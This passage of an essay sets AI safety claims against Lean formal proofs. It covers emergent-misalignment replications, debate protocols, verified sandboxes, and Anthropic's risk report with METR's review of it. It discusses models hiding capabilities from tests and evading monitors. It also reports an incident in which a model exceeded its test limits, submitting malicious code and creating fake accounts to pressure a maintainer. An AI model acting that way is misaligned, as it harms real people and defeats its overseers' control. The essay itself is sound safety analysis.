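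Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest replication so far, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 published datasets, with the same settings throughout, and graded the answers with two judges from different companies. On the original eight questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. They didn't test GPT-4o, so this doesn't refute the result for that model, but a researcher can't expect the original recipe to produce misalignment in an open model, though several other datasets did.

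Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, using 3,202 test items. If a model shows a behavior at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, they report

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

so a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 0.2, a fifth of the possible increase. Insecure code scored 0.18 for discrimination, so even with a rate of zero on the original questions it had changed the models' behavior. Bad mathematics also had a rate of zero, but scored 0.31 for deception.

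The average change across all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Betley and colleagues had reported "very consistent" evidence that larger models show a stronger effect. That may be true within some model families, but it can't be assumed for models in general. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect damage to the model rather than misalignment.

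The judge is another source of variation. Domingues and colleagues cite Gupta and others, who regraded the same answers with different judges and cutoffs and got substantially different misalignment rates. In the earlier example, a second judge that gave "20" and "40" equal probability would produce a score of 30, and the answer would no longer count as misaligned.

### A control and a remedy that partly failed

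More than a year after the first report, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used the original data unchanged to retest the control in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason. Several of them had worked on the original study, so they were correcting their own result, not checking it independently. After this training, GPT-4.1 still appeared aligned on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the researchers added a note that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes. With the same note, GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent, so the original control largely holds for that model.

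The idea that apparent intent drives the effect relied heavily on this control. The 7.1 percent result doesn't refute that idea, since it is far below the 50 percent that GPT-4.1 reaches when nobody asks for the insecure code. But a stated good reason doesn't completely remove the effect, although it first seemed to.

Claims about remedies had a similar history. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal. Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery in their Qwen model, after 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They didn't test GPT-4o, so Wang's result may not have the same flaw.

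Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o by training it on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. It then passed the standard test, but 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. Mixing the harmless conversations in with the insecure code left much more misalignment that the standard test missed. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it had to answer as a Python string.

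### Why it happens, and whether it matters in practice

Wang and colleagues offer the best-known explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into about two million simpler features, and looked for those that became more active after bad training. One of them, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model learns many characters from its initial training data, and training on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they are likely to give bad advice.

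Outsiders can't look inside GPT-4o to check this, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features in those models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent, and the method also worked in reverse. This is good evidence that such features can control the behavior, but weaker evidence that they are the reason the effects of narrow training spread.

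Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, address that second question by showing that a model can learn to misbehave in the narrow task alone if training penalizes changes elsewhere, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. Others doubt some of the evidence from inside the models. Turner's team had seen an abrupt internal change during training, but Rao and colleagues saw one only the first time they made their model misaligned. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another.

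It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary training, where bad examples are usually rare and often written by people. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0 percent on the main test, though they became more deceptive. Researchers at Anthropic have reported emergent misalignment from cheating in the kind of reinforcement learning used for the company's products. The mixing experiments also suggest that a developer who runs only standard tests could miss the effect.

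### Citing an experiment instead of a lemma

Later work can rely on the modest claim that training on narrowly harmful examples makes some models misaligned on unrelated questions, while training on matched harmless examples doesn't, at least on the standard test. Separate teams have found this in several model families, using new data and different judges.

A lemma in Lean states all its conditions. For emergent misalignment, the known conditions include the model, the data, the training settings, the wording of the questions and the judge, and nobody knows whether the list is complete. Researchers took over a year to discover the effect of mentioning a class. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so their error bars cover the uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from variation between training runs.

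Lean flags the proofs that break when a definition changes, but no program flags the papers that relied on the classroom control. Researchers can protect themselves by reproducing the effect in their own model before they build on it. Domingues and colleagues could hardly make Qwen3.8-27B misaligned, possibly because their training method left part of the network unchanged. Someone who tested a remedy on that model without first reproducing the effect would find no misalignment afterward and might conclude that the remedy worked.

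## Debate protocols and model bounds: alignment claims proved as theorems

Emergent misalignment is an experimental finding, but a few researchers have tried to prove other claims about AI safety as theorems. Some proofs are about methods for supervising AI systems, and others are about a single trained model or the software around it.

### Debate as a way to supervise long work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. Two systems argue about whether a piece of work is right, and a person judges the argument. Their theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only moderately more computation than the work itself,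 even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher writes a plan to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, which the theory represents with an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. Because people disagree, the oracle answers "yes" to each question with some probability, and each consultation is a new random draw.

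There are three players, whose names come from the Lean version:

- Alice, an AI system, carries out the plan and records each step.
- Bob, another AI system, can stop the debate at any step that looks wrong.
- Vera, the verifier, checks only the step where Bob stopped. Vera alone consults real people, while Alice and Bob rely on their own predictions of what people would say.

If people always agreed, the debate would be simple. A wrong conclusion needs at least one wrong step, so Bob would point to it and Vera would check it. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use random numbers:

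1. Alice states the probability that a rater would call a certain study flawed, say ¾.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither can steer the result if the other chooses at random.
3. If the result is at most ¾, the record says "flawed". Otherwise it says "not flawed".
4. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate. If Bob stops, Vera puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to ¾.
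5. If Bob never stops, the last line of the record is the answer.

Lightly simplified, the Lean code for one step is:

```lean
def step (y) := do
  let p ← alice y
  if ← bob y p then
    let x ← bernoulli p
    return .continue (x :: y)
  else
    return .stop (← vera y p)
```

Here `y` is the record so far, `p` is Alice's probability, and `bernoulli p` is a random answer that is "yes" with probability `p`.

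### The theorem and its stability condition

Small errors can add up over a long plan. Alice might shade every probability by an amount too small for Vera to detect and still change the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be stable. Write $O$ for the real oracle and $O'$ for any other. The plan is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every input,

$$\bigl|P[\text{yes with } O] - P[\text{yes with } O']\bigr| \;<\; K \cdot \max_z \bigl|P[O(z)=\text{yes}] - P[O'(z)=\text{yes}]\bigr|.$$

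In other words, if no judgement shifts by more than 1 percentage point, the conclusion shifts by less than $K$ points.

Suppose the plan says "yes" with probability above ⅔ when the right answer is "yes", and below ⅓ when it is "no". Then, by the theorem, if the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice gets Vera to say "yes" with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If the right answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps that probability to at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. These odds are weak, but the majority verdict of 101 separate debates would be right about 98 percent of the time.

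For a plan with $T$ steps and questions of length $l$, the costs are as follows, up to constant factors:

| Resource | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing time for each debater | $K^2\, T \log T$ |
| Computing time for Vera | $K^2 + l \log T$ |
| Human judgements | $K^2$ |

The last row doesn't contain $T$, so if $K$ stays fixed, a plan with a million steps needs no more human judgements than one with a thousand.

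Whether $K$ stays small depends on how someone writes the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and the plan approves it only if a rater approves every clause. A good contract always passes if raters always approve good clauses, but it passes with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, if they approve each one with probability 0.999. Lowering each approval probability by 0.001 therefore lowers the contract's chance of passing by about 0.632, so $K$ is at least 632 and $K^2$ is at least about 400,000. Asking people about all 1,000 clauses would take far less work.

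A better plan asks 101 raters about each clause and takes the majority answer. If raters reliably tell good clauses from bad, $K$ falls below 3. The plan now needs 101,000 judgements, but Alice predicts nearly all of them, and Vera asks people about at most one clause.

The constant factors are also large. In the published protocol, Vera takes $192\,d^2 \ln 100$ samples, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. Even with $K = 1$, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. A tighter proof could probably reduce this number a lot, because the gap between ⅔ and 3/5 leaves room for much larger errors than this protocol allows. The theorem shows that the human effort needn't grow with the length of the work, but it doesn't give a practical procedure.

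### What Lean checked and what the theorem assumes

Irving wrote the Lean version mainly to learn Lean 4. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a chat post announcing it, Irving (2023) called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". According to the documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code proves that the protocol gives the right answer and counts the questions each player asks the oracle. It doesn't cover other computing time or memory, so Lean has checked the last row of the table but not Vera's running time. The Lean version also takes its random numbers from outside instead of from the debaters, and its constants differ from the paper's. Where the paper and the code differ, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the code.

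Anyone who wants to use this result to supervise an AI system has to accept several assumptions that Lean can't check:

- **People's answers define the truth.** The oracle may be noisy, but if most raters share a mistaken belief, the honest debater has to defend it.
- **The debaters can predict people's answers.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may attribute too much ability to AI systems, and ask whether approximate predictions would do.
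- **People could check the whole record, given enough time.** Some correct reasoning may have no version that people can follow step by step.
- **Training finds the honest strategy.** The theorem shows that an honest strategy exists and wins more often than not. The proposed training has the two models play against each other, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn that strategy.
- **Bob keeps looking for mistakes after training.** In everyday use nobody consults people, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

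The third assumption is closely tied to a known weakness of debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to produce, with little effort, a long argument with a flaw that the honest debater can't find in a reasonable time. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by covering only work that an honest debater can redo step by step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) addressed it with a new kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. The Lean documentation covers only the 2023 result.

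### Proving that a small model is accurate

The debate theorem applies to any systems that follow the rules. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved bounds for particular trained models. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models differed only in their random seeds and averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

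Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that computes a number from a model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every model $M$ with this design,

$$C(M) \;\le\; \text{accuracy of } M.$$

Running $C$ on a model gives a guaranteed lower bound for that model. The argument is reusable, like a lemma in mathlib, so if somebody retrains the model, they only have to run $C$ again.

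The simplest $C$ tries all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. This gives the exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a larger model. To find a shorter $C$, Gross and colleagues worked out how their models compute the answer. The model gives each input number a weight, then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 20 gets roughly 20,000 times the weight of 12 and dominates the output.

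Because the output is a weighted mixture, the model can't fail on a complicated input if it succeeds on certain simpler ones. Take the input 5, 9, 30, 12. It is enough to check inputs made from the largest number, the last number and one other, so the proof checks 5 with 30 and 12, and separately 9 with 30 and 12. The number of combinations falls from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything they leave out:

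| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A further simplification, without the tricks | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding a model improves a bound. Suppose one part of a model contributes 10 when a certain input is 0 and nothing when it is 1. A second part contributes within 1 of −10 when the input is 0 and within 1 of 0 when it is 1. The total is never below −1. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 11 = −11, because it lets the input be 1 for the first part and 0 for the second. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on this input can move its average for each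 input value into the first part. The first part is then 0 in both cases and the remainder is at least −1, so the proof gives the exact bound of −1.

A proof has to assume the worst case for anything about a model that people don't understand. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule that out. In these models, assuming the worst about how such errors combine gave an estimate orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound worthless. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network don't build up.

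The proofs also aren't machine-checked the way a Lean proof is. The paper gives the general arguments in ordinary mathematical writing, and $C$ is an ordinary program, so a reader has to trust that both are correct.

The models in the study had one layer and lacked some standard components of language models. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Wu and others in 2024 and Jaburi and others in 2025 developed the method further. The paper presents the method as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. That use seems more promising than a guarantee for a commercial language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the "three at a time" proof would have to check about 10¹⁵ combinations even for a one-layer model, and a deep model has many more places for errors to build up.

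A guarantee for a language model would also need a definition of the right answer. The method accepts any scoring rule, and "the largest of four numbers" is easy to write as one. But somebody would have to write a formula for "honest" or "harmless" before anyone could prove a bound on it.

### Programs that prove things about each other

Some alignment theory is already pure mathematics. One example is the question of whether two programs can cooperate if each can read the other's code. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they do cooperate, even though each seems to wait for the other. Under this theorem, a suitable formal system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.

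Let $P$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If $P$ is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and $P$ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so by Löb's theorem the system proves $P$. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A proof assistant can check an argument like this completely, but it is an open question how closely real AI systems resemble programs that search for proofs about one another.

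Anyone who formalizes such theory in Lean has to supply much of the groundwork. The LessWrong user lunatic at large found almost no game theory in mathlib and only scattered attempts elsewhere (*lunatic at large's shortform*). Irving had likewise written a small theory of probability for the debate proof because mathlib's version was awkward for the purpose.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious program aims at guarantees about what AI systems do in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three components:

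- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

A toy example in Lean shows how they fit together. A controller reads a room's temperature every minute and runs the heater only when the reading is below 46 degrees:

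```lean
theorem stays_below (T : ℕ → ℝ) (start : T 0 < 49)
    (heating : ∀ n, T n < 46 → T (n+1) ≤ T n + 3)
    (idle : ∀ n, 46 ≤ T n → T (n+1) ≤ T n) :
    ∀ n, T n < 49 := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ n ih =>
    rcases lt_or_ge (T n) 46 with h | h
    · linarith [heating n h]
    · linarith [idle n h]
```

The two lines `heating` and `idle` state the world model. With the heater on, the room warms by at most 3 degrees a minute, and with the heater off, it doesn't warm at all. The specification is that the temperature stays below 49. Lean, the verifier, confirms that the specification follows.

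But the Lean proof assumes the world model. If the building catches fire, `idle` is false and the theorem no longer applies to the room. Lean also cannot check whether 49 degrees is a safe limit. The result is conditional, like the first formal disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which assumed two theorems. Unlike those theorems, which somebody could later prove, a statement about a real room cannot be proved.

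Andrew Dickson makes this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers who verified the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. In one analysis, software accounted for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

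One of the proposal's co-authors replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, though not on behalf of the whole group. The co-author accepts that guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model needs to be accurate, not necessarily exact. For example, the heater model doesn't predict the temperature, but allows for any rate of warming up to 3 degrees a minute. For the virus, the co-author suggests asking only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This would mean checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, which would be much easier than simulating a body. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, a drawback the co-author accepts.

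This is a good answer to the demand for exact prediction, but a cautious model can still leave something out. Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a person's cells, which a test for viral entry would miss. The protein predictions would also have to be reliable. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

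The co-author's other main defense is to monitor the system while it runs. If the room warms by 4 degrees in a minute, the world model is wrong, and a simple backup controller can take over. Monitoring is useful even with a proof, because the monitor tests the world model that the proof assumes. This answers a commenter on the same post, who objects that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the monitor has to detect the problem in time, so the co-author describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety.

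The co-author concedes more about specifications, saying that the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that science understands well, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to write a cautious model of human psychology, given that the proposal is meant for AI systems that might manipulate people. The answer seems to be to keep such systems away from people and let them produce only outputs that a verifier can check, which would rule out most current uses of language models.

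### No crashes in 123 software libraries

Both sides agree that verification works best for software, and AI has greatly reduced the effort it takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal, who also worked on the study of small transformers, are among its authors. Earlier work of this kind took experts years, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

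The project got its specifications from tests that already existed. Programmers often check a library with fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random or strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to the library. Claude's task was to replace "no crash on the inputs we tried" with

$$\text{for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.}$$

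EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines "normally" as without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points.

The Rocq code runs to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

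This project also has a world model, which describes how a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system behave. It is far easier to trust than a model of a cell, because engineers design RISC-V chips to follow a written standard. The specification is just as manageable, because people agree on what a crash is and that it is undesirable.

The guarantees are still narrow. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, while most personal computers and phones use other processors, which run different machine code. They cover a library only as the fuzz tests use it, and a program that doesn't crash can still give a wrong answer. Claude proved a stronger guarantee for zlib, a compression program in Linux, showing that the code follows the published standard for its data format. Most software has no such standard to prove against. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that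 as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the rest of the evidence here supports their argument.

Proofs like these could help with AI safety by covering the sandbox that confines an AI system or the software that records its actions. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified tools, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. A verified sandbox would make it harder for a model to escape, but the proof would not show whether the model will try. To address that question, developers rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

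## Anthropic's risk report: alignment claims that rest on argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, argues at length that the company's AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. The strongest were Claude Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release. The company rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

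METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October and agreed with the conclusion but found much of the argument for it inadequate (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Lean has no equivalent verdict, because a theorem remains unproved if its proof fails.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

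Engineers wrote safety cases for oil platforms, railways and aircraft long before anyone wrote one for AI. A common notation for them has three elements:

- A **claim** is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model has no dangerous hidden goals".
- **Evidence** is something that people can inspect, such as the model's results on a set of alignment tests.
- An **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example that a model with such goals would have failed some of the tests.

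One claim can support another, so a safety case forms a dependency graph much like a blueprint. Lean has checked every step from one lemma to the next in a finished blueprint, whereas people have to judge the steps in a safety case. Two reviewers can accept the same test results but disagree about what follows from them.

A safety case can also miss a fatal hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that led to the fire.

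### Anthropic's argument as a graph

The August report covers the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems could use that access to make a later disaster more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including a model planting flaws in code to help future models and a model copying itself to outside computers.

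Anthropic then separates misalignment that it already knows about from misalignment that it may have missed, which could be pervasive (present in most situations) or context-dependent (present only in some). For each kind, the risk is roughly

$$P(\text{it exists}) \times (\text{harm if nobody stops it}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it}).$$

The first factor is high for known misalignment, so Anthropic has to argue that the other two are low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mostly on the first factor, because it says only that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm.

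The main claims, in simplified wording, fit together like this:

```text
The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low
├─ Known misalignment would do little harm (Claim 2) *
│    evidence: misbehavior seen so far
├─ Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3) *
│    evidence: earlier models, experiments that made models
│    misaligned on purpose, the training process, alignment tests
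├─ Unknown context-dependent misalignment would do little harm (Claim 4) *
│    evidence: similar but weaker; limits on what models can do
├─ People would probably prevent the harm (Claims 5 and 6)
│    evidence: monitoring, sandboxes, review of code changes
├─ The eight pathways cover the main dangers (Claim 7)
│    evidence: Anthropic's own search for others
└─ Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8)
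     evidence: hard to do unnoticed, and few people have a motive

* relies on Claim 1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities
     evidence: capability tests
```

Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to undermine the methods people use to evaluate and control it. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, these abilities include keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people can't read.

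Claim 1 matters so much because a clean test result means little if the model can hide. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and tests would reveal it 90 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

If the model hides the tendency so well that tests would reveal it only 20 percent of the time, the same clean result leaves about an 8 percent chance that the model has the tendency. An error in Claim 1 would therefore weaken three other claims, like an error in a lemma that several theorems use.

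Part of Claim 5 is a chain of its own. Anthropic argues that a harmful model would probably make many attempts, that some of them would happen where it is being monitored, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that people would then act. If the monitoring catches each attempt with probability $q$, independently of the others, it catches at least one of $n$ attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

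If monitoring catches each attempt with probability $q = 0.1$, the chance of catching at least one of $n = 20$ attempts is about 88 percent. But the attempts may not be independent. A monitor that can't recognize a certain trick will miss it all 20 times, and a single successful attempt may be enough to do the damage. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about harm from one-off actions than about plans that require a model to avoid detection for a long time.

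### What METR accepted

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second objection is serious because a finding of low risk is no evidence that the risk is low if the methods would have produced the same finding when the risk was higher.

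The reviewers also read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the calculation above, lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.03 cuts the chance of catching at least one attempt from 88 percent to 46 percent. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why the withheld evidence matters to Claim 5. Readers of the public report couldn't have corrected for the weaker monitoring, and they still can't check whether METR did so correctly.

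The review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. A week before the review appeared, Anthropic had announced much broader access for METR, without a veto.

Reviewers can get more access without everyone else getting more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

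Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR as a reviewer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that it can be frank, but the conflict of interest remains.

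### A valid argument with three doubtful premises

A proof assistant could still check one part of a safety case, namely whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Here is a much simplified version of Anthropic's argument:

1. The model can't hide dangerous behavior from the tests.
2. The tests found no dangerous behavior.
3. Every dangerous model would either show dangerous behavior in the tests or be able to hide it.

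It follows that the model isn't dangerous. In Lean:

```lean
theorem not_dangerous {Model : Type}
    {CanHide FailsTests Dangerous : Model → Prop} (m : Model)
    (p₁ : ¬ CanHide m)
    (p₂ : ¬ FailsTests m)
    (p₃ : ∀ x, Dangerous x → FailsTests x ∨ CanHide x) :
    ¬ Dangerous m := by
  intro h
  rcases p₃ m h with fails | hides
  · exact p₂ fails
  · exact p₁ hides
```

The proof supposes that the model is dangerous. The third premise then implies that the model either fails the tests or can hide, and the other two premises rule out both. The theorem needs no axioms, so `#print axioms` lists none. The premises don't appear there because they are part of the theorem's statement, as with the first formal disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

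All three premises remain open to doubt. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to hide, and the testers might have overlooked a failure. The third premise is probably false as written, because a model that is dangerous only in situations the tests never create would pass without hiding anything.

Lean can't assess these doubts, but it can check how they add up. If the premises have probabilities of 95, 90 and 90 percent, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 percent, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 75 percent likely. Although each premise sounds fairly safe, a 25 percent chance that a model is dangerous would be unacceptable. The conclusion may be much more likely than 75 percent, since it can be true even if a premise is false, but showing that would take another argument.

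### When a new model arrives

The first two premises are about the model `m`, but the third is about all models, so later arguments can reuse it. If someone tries to apply the theorem to a new model with the old `p₁`, Lean reports a type mismatch, because a proof that one model can't hide doesn't show that another can't. The old theorem is still true, but people are now asking about the new model.

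From the start, Anthropic has had to decide whether a safety argument about one model still holds for the next. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models as of that summer was very low but not fully negligible. The argument was mainly about Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic set out conditions for extending it to later models. The argument covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treated this scope as a separate claim. Anthropic redid the argument in February 2026, in April for Mythos Preview, and again in August.

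METR accepted the August conclusion because of limited model capabilities. That is a good reason to think a model is safe while its capabilities stay limited, but it is likely to stop applying especially quickly because companies try to make each new model more capable. Evidence that a model is well aligned or that monitoring works might carry over better to new models, but METR found that evidence lacking.

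New evidence about the same model can also undermine a premise. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. These included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the risk report ten days after the disclosure. Its assessment came out on October 23, three days after METR's review.

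The incident is directly relevant to Claim 2, that known misalignment would do little harm. It doesn't refute the claim, since the institute found no resulting harm, but a reader of the August report should want that part of the argument redone. No program flags the affected claims here, as Lean would in a proof. But a company could record which model, test and date each premise depends on, so that after a new incident people could at least find the claims they need to reconsider.

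### What would count as scheming

Some premises, such as "the model isn't scheming," are hard to assess because people don't agree on what the words mean. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "scheming" for a model that deliberately does well in training to gain power later. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, uses a broader definition in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), where the word means covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding true abilities and aims.

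Mythos 5's fake accounts were deceptive. They count as scheming in Carlsmith's sense only if the model had also behaved well in training as part of a plan to gain power. It is less clear whether they count under Apollo's definition, because the model was trying to complete its assigned task, but by means nobody had approved. People who agree on every fact in the transcripts could therefore still disagree about whether the model schemed.

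Carlsmith discusses the wider problem in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Reviewers of empirical work can repeat an experiment or test a prediction on new data. Experiments and formal proofs often can't settle conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to look for or whether a safety argument succeeds, so reviewers have to judge the reasoning directly. In fields like philosophy, experts can disagree about such reasoning for a long time. Carlsmith is especially concerned about research by AI systems, since a misaligned system could slant an argument in ways reviewers don't notice. He suggests that automating empirical research first could help people develop better ways to oversee conceptual research.

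Writing parts of such an argument in Lean would still be useful. The two meanings of scheming could become two definitions:

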